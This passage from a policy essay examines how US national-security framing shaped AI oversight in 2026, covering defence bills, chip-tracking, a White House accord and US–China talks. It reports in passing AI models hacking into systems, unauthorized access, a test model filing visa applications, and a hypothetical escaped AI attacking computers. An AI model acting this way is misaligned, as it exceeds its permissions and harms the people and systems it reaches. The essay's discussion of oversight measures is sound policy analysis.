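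Concern about China can also be a reason to publish. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, arguing that its research helped American companies compete and warned them about unsafe Chinese models. His letter is in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). By the autumn the centre was again publishing some work on testing methods, though the public learns much less from a benchmark than from the results for a named model. The centre's independence was also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

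### Safety standards for military AI

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that talk of an arms race has lowered the standard of proof for military AI. The paper comes from AI Now, a research organization that also criticized the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute.

The argument starts from how engineers judge dangerous equipment. Society first decides how much risk it will accept for a particular use, and engineers then show that the system stays within that limit. In one common scheme, a safety system at the highest level may fail no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed. The evidence has to cover a specific use, much as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

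AI companies usually test a model's general abilities and try to provoke harmful answers. Khlaaf and Myers West say these tests can't show whether a model is safe for uses such as choosing targets. They accuse AI developers of borrowing terms like "safety case" while dropping the requirements behind them, so officials may think a system meets a standard it was never tested against. Company secrecy and military classification then make the mistake hard to find.

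Their main example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to work out how to evaluate models like those behind chatbots for military use. When it ended, the Pentagon created a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" and said little about how that unit would test systems. The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

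The example shows that the Pentagon chose speed without explaining its safety standard, but not that it approved a system an older standard would have rejected. An arms race also doesn't have to lower standards. Khlaaf and Myers West trace modern risk limits to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who developed them during the arms race with the Soviet Union.

Policy has also changed since Khlaaf and Myers West wrote. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 6 June 2026 that requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the national security agencies, which are the methods Khlaaf and Myers West wanted. The memorandum also orders the agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so its effect will depend on which barriers officials consider necessary.

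A dispute with Anthropic is better evidence that defence needs can override a safeguard. In February 2026 the company wanted the Pentagon to agree not to use Claude to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only the Pentagon could set such rules, and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which largely barred it from federal contracts. The government had a fair point that a supplier should not set military policy. But the penalty gave other developers a reason not to ask for similar limits, and Congress had not set its own.

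Military AI policy without any security framing is hard to imagine, but a military could want AI without feeling that it was in a race with China. Such a military would probably still have bought the technology, with more time to test it. The framing here seems to work mainly by creating urgency, since the Pentagon does not oppose safety standards in general and has long had strict ones for other equipment.

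Khlaaf and Myers West don't think warnings about loss of control are the answer. They regard many of these warnings as speculation that companies use to make their products seem powerful and to take over decisions about risk. It was easier to argue that the warnings were speculation before July 2026. But their objection to companies making these decisions still applies, because being right about a danger doesn't entitle a company to choose how much of it everyone else must accept.

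### The dispute over *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay recommends much of what these critics fear. He predicts that AI could soon do the work of AI researchers and then improve itself very quickly, and concludes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He expects the government to take over development in a secret project and urges companies to secure their research before China steals it.

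Aschenbrenner takes loss of control seriously, but he argues that America can be cautious later only if it races now. A lead of a year or two, he says, would let it spend an extra six months on safety at the critical moment, while a lead of a month or two would not.

Critics reply that the essay helps to create the race it predicts. If American officials treat superintelligence as a weapon they must have first, Chinese officials will reasonably do the same, and an agreement to slow down becomes much harder. Nathan Sears described this failure, in which the nation's security displaces humanity's. The critics also doubt that a government would ever use its lead to slow down. The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb, but continued it after Germany's defeat. A secret project would also exclude many of the people most likely to object. If superintelligence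 could defeat nuclear deterrence, as the essay suggests, a rival that saw it coming might attack first.

This is a serious objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, but a weaker one to using national security as a reason for safety tests at home.

Aschenbrenner's defenders answer that states rarely act on threats they don't see as their own. National security officials have money, legal powers and the attention of presidents. The defenders argue that people who refuse to address these officials in security terms will have less influence, even if their argument is purer.

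The events of 2026 give each side some support. After more than a year of removing restrictions on AI, the Trump administration began to build a testing scheme when models became good enough to break into American computer systems, a threat it considered its responsibility. But the scheme measures hacking ability, relies on voluntary participation and keeps its results from the public.

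## How security framing can help oversight become law

Security framing has put some oversight of AI into law, but most of it binds government agencies. AI companies' main federal commitments since July 2026 are voluntary. The clearest exception was a legal duty on developers, created by a 2023 executive order, that also covered loss of control. President Trump repealed it in 2025.

The difference matters most when somebody fails to comply. An agency has to answer to Congress and the president. A company can be fined or sued for breaking a legal duty, but mainly risks its reputation if it breaks a voluntary promise.

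### Advanced AI in the defence bills

Congress addressed human control of AI in the defence act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. The act includes a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One of these safeguards is the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. A positive action is something a person has to do before a launch can go ahead, so a system that fired unless somebody stopped it would break the principle.

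The statement applies only to the US government, and it has little force even there because it carries no penalty. In 2023, Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others had proposed a stricter rule that would have banned using federal money to launch nuclear weapons with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. Congress did not pass the ban, which would have made it illegal for officials to spend money that way.

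The fiscal 2026 defence act ordered the Defense Secretary to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must write a policy for the "evaluation, adoption, governance, and risk mitigation" of systems more advanced than any that existed when the act passed. It must also forecast which technologies might lead to artificial general intelligence and study what rival countries are doing. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

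These duties all fall on the Pentagon and concern systems that the armed forces might use. The committee's policy does not cover a model that a developer runs only internally, however dangerous it is. Even so, Congress enacted this provision in the same bill from which negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act, probably partly because the provision belonged to defence planning and imposed no duties on companies.

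The same act comes closer to regulating developers through the Pentagon's purchases. It required the department to draw up standards for securing the AI it buys against threats such as theft and tampering, and to write them into contracts. The standards legally bind only the developers that sign those contracts. They also mainly protect a model from outsiders and don't address what the model itself might do.

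### What chip checks could show about a training run

Officials who enforce export controls want to know where advanced chips are and who is using them. Officials overseeing frontier developers would want the same information, because a very large training run needs many chips for a long time.

A rough calculation shows how many. Nvidia's H100, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several American bills and laws, would therefore need this many chips:

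10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

Blackwell chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them, but still many thousands. That many would be hard to hide from a government that knew where the chips were.

If chipmakers used signal timing to meet the Chip Security Act's location requirement, the speed of light would limit how far away a chip could be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Signals from several servers would narrow the area enough to catch many chips that have gone to the wrong country, but usually not enough to identify a building.

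A regulator could compare the chips' locations with developers' declared training runs and ask about any large cluster that was unaccounted for. But the bill covers only exports, not chips that American developers use at home. Chipmakers might build the location feature into every chip to avoid making two versions, though American owners would still have no duty to let the government use it.

A chip's location also doesn't show what the chip is doing. The same cluster could be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a location check would presumably have found all of OpenAI's chips where they were supposed to be.

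Computing records would be more informative. A cloud company's bills show how many chips each customer rented and for how long, which puts an upper limit on the size of any training run on them. If the Commerce Department used the powers in the Remote Access Security Act, cloud companies would need to know a good deal about their foreign customers. The act would not cover American customers, though, and a developer that uses its own data centres has no cloud bills.

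The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check in 2023. Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a log of the training run. Inspectors would later sample chips at random and repeat small parts of the logged run to check whether the fingerprints matched. If a tenth of the chips had worked on an undeclared run, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Inspectors could then tell whether the developer had described its training honestly, but they would still have to test the finished model to find out whether it deceived people or resisted shutdown.

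### The reporting duty of 2023

The Biden administration's 2023 executive order used a security law, the Defense Production Act, to get information from American AI developers. The act is a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training the most powerful models had to report on the training, how they protected the weights and the results of safety tests. The order's definition of such models listed three dangers: weapons, cyberattacks and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

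The best evidence that security framing can help oversight is that the administration justified a legal duty on American developers as a defence measure, and the duty covered loss of control as well as hostile use.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau proposed making the reports quarterly for any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or had a large enough computing cluster. The bureau had not finished the rule when Trump repealed the order four months later. Biden could create the duty without a new act of Congress, so he could do it quickly and Trump could remove it just as quickly. The Senate's Remote Access Security Act later used almost the same phrase about evading human control, but it applies the phrase only to foreign users.

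### Security agencies and the White House accord

The Trump administration has also given security officials a large role in dealing with developers, but its documents differ on whether those officials should look for misalignment or only for hostile use.

The June 2026 executive order that set up classified tests of hacking ability mainly addresses hostile use. Its policy section, as printed in the Federal Register, calls for hardening computer systems "against external threats" and protecting American inventions from "theft by adversaries". Earlier drafts asked developers for 90 days of access to a model before its release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), but the final order asks for 30. Developers can find out in advance whether an unfinished model is likely to qualify, according to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive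 access to new AI before anyone else*. The order puts duties on agencies, but developers take part voluntarily.

Trump's national security memorandum of the same month covers both dangers. It requires agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says agencies must also ensure that the systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable". The second requirement is a duty to prevent loss of control, but it applies to the government as a user of AI.

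On 29 September, after a summer of incidents, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
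2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole system and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord therefore explicitly covers misalignment. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways", which fairly describes what happened in July. By then Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own, and Anthropic had reported a fourth case of unauthorized access.

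But the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president expressed a similar view that day, preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Under the accord, the auditors answer to the company's board, whereas Illinois's law will make part of each audit public.

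A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a signatory that falsely told customers it had hired an auditor. The accord also allows for its terms to become laws or regulations later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

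Trump signed his order on the term "super intelligence" the same day. The accord is a separate document (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), so the order gives the accord's promises no legal force.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, and the head of the government's personnel office, Scott Kupor. The task force's stated purpose is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That purpose is vague, but AFP's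 *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests that the administration did not intend to create a new regulator.

The task force's work covers more than hostile use. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the study's three subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and other problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, which sounds more like misalignment than an attack.

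The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". They did not say what would happen to a company that ignored them, and the participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. On 3 December the chairs and company leaders agreed to set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including the end of the month for hiring outside auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Illinois won't require audits until 2028, so the voluntary scheme could get auditors into companies a year earlier. But the task force can only apply pressure, unlike Illinois, which can enforce its requirement.

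That pressure may be considerable, because the government is a major customer and can make things difficult for a developer, as Anthropic learned from its dispute with the Pentagon. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective but needs the government's collaboration. A security agency can help a willing company, but it is less clear how this would work with an unwilling one. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security the power to order an unwilling company to shut down its system.

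### An antitrust exemption in the defence bill

The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could raise an antitrust problem. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A shared test for biological risks would probably be lawful. But if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models by three months, even for safety, they would look a lot like a cartel restricting its output.

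Some senators had already tried to deal with this earlier in 2026 by securing a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). By September, the wider debate over AI safety had made their effort more significant.

Congress has made similar exceptions for security before. A 2015 law protects companies from antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats, and the Defense Production Act offers some protection to companies that cooperate under government-sponsored agreements. The defence bill was therefore a natural place for the proposal.

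An exemption permits companies to cooperate but doesn't require them to. It would remove a real obstacle for developers that want to slow down together, and an excuse for those that don't. A company that refused to join could still take customers from the others while they waited. The exemption would also need to be narrow, because companies that can lawfully discuss release dates may be tempted to discuss prices too.

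### Amodei's bargain

Amodei wants Congress to pair tighter controls on China with stricter rules for American developers. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes a post in which he said he would accept a verifiable pause in advanced AI development if it was "truly global" and included China, but thought this unlikely. He proposed instead to "pace the frontier in democracies with strong regulation" and hold China back through chip export controls, a crackdown on distillation, and much better security at the companies.

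His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out the domestic half. The law would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. It would also let the government block risky training, and it might make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These two measures would limit development itself.

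The bargain addresses House Speaker Mike Johnson's complaint that America would lose its edge over China if it slowed down. It offers something both to members who care mainly about China and to those who care mainly about loss of control. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument for gaining a lead and using it for safety, but he relied on the government to slow down when the time came, whereas Amodei would put a mechanism for slowing down into law beforehand.

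The plan's success depends partly on the size of America's lead over China. Two 90-day waits would take six months, and the lead may be shorter than that. Tighter chip controls would have to lengthen it, but they act slowly because China keeps the chips it already has.

Congress could also enact the chip bills without the developer rules, leaving supporters of those rules with less to bargain with. A single bill combining the two could prevent this, but opponents of either part would probably oppose it.

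Amodei's own interests are another difficulty. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, and a large company can afford compliance costs that a small one can't. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who was leaving Congress, objected that technology executives write the rules for themselves and pay for politicians' campaigns. These are good reasons for Congress to write its own text, but they don't show that the duties are wrong, and a power to block risky training would apply to Anthropic as well.

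### The talks with China

An agreement between the US and Chinese governments would make Amodei's bargain easier, because neither would have to fear that the other was using a pause to overtake it. A modest precedent came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress enacted its own nuclear statement a few weeks later.

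Trump and Xi went somewhat further in autumn 2026. After their September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. They met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without explaining them, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

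Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific version of the agreement, that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included it. If the agreement exists, it is a political commitment between two governments about how their armed forces use AI, and it doesn't restrict how OpenAI or DeepSeek train their models.

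The incident channel between the United States and China may prove more useful. If an AI system escaped from a company in one country and began attacking computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before anyone mistook it for an act of war. To do that, the American government would need the company to report the escape quickly. A promise to notify China could therefore become an argument for mandatory incident reports, which no federal law yet requires.

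Limits on training would be much harder to agree on, because each side would want proof that the other was complying. Chip checks could help monitor American-made chips in China, but Chinese developers also use domestic chips, and Beijing would have little reason to accept a system built to enforce American export controls. Beijing would presumably want inspections of American data centres too.

### Committees and reports

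The table shows who would have to do what under each measure, as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Who is bound | Danger covered | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement | Government, with no penalty | Loss of human control over nuclear weapons | In force since December 2024 |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Defense Department | Risks of very advanced AI; rivals' progress | Report due January 2027 |
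| Reporting duty of 2023 | Developers, by law | Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Repealed January 2025 |
| Chip Security Act | Chip exporters, if enacted | Smuggling | Leaders reportedly agreed to include it in the defence bill |
| June 2026 executive order | Agencies; developers volunteer | Hacking and theft | In force |
| White House accord | Companies, voluntarily | Misalignment, cyber, biological and chemical risks | Outside auditors due by the end of December |
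| Antitrust exemption | Nobody; it permits cooperation | Depends on what companies agree | Secured in the defence bill earlier in 2026 |
| Amodei's plan | Developers, if enacted | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Proposal |
| US–China understandings | Both governments, politically | Military use and AI incidents | No written text on military use |

Critics can fairly object that these openings lead to committees and reports while developers carry on as before. None of the measures in force limits what a company may train. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) describes a first meeting of the Super Intelligence Force that produced protocols, a risk study and committees. The accord could make a law less likely if members of Congress decide that the companies are now dealing with the problem. But it can't have caused the Senate's safety talks to fail, because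 they had already stalled by the day Trump and the companies signed it.

Committees have sometimes led to binding rules. In the defence act for fiscal 2019, Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to carry out a national security study. The commission recommended a national law on reporting cyber incidents in 2020. In 2022, after a ransomware attack had shut down a major fuel pipeline, Congress required companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious attacks. The process took years, and companies were still preparing for the detailed rules in September 2026.

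Congress also has ways to make the government take a report seriously. For example, the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 restricts some officials' travel until they meet certain objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Congress has no comparable leverage over a developer that ignores a voluntary accord.

The steering committee's report is due at the end of January 2027, and the task force's 120 days run out about two weeks later. By then Democrats will be choosing the subjects of hearings. If the president's advisers conclude that control of advanced models is a serious problem, sponsors of the loss-of-control bills can cite a source that Republicans can't easily dismiss. But the White House could keep the findings secret, as it did with its testing framework.
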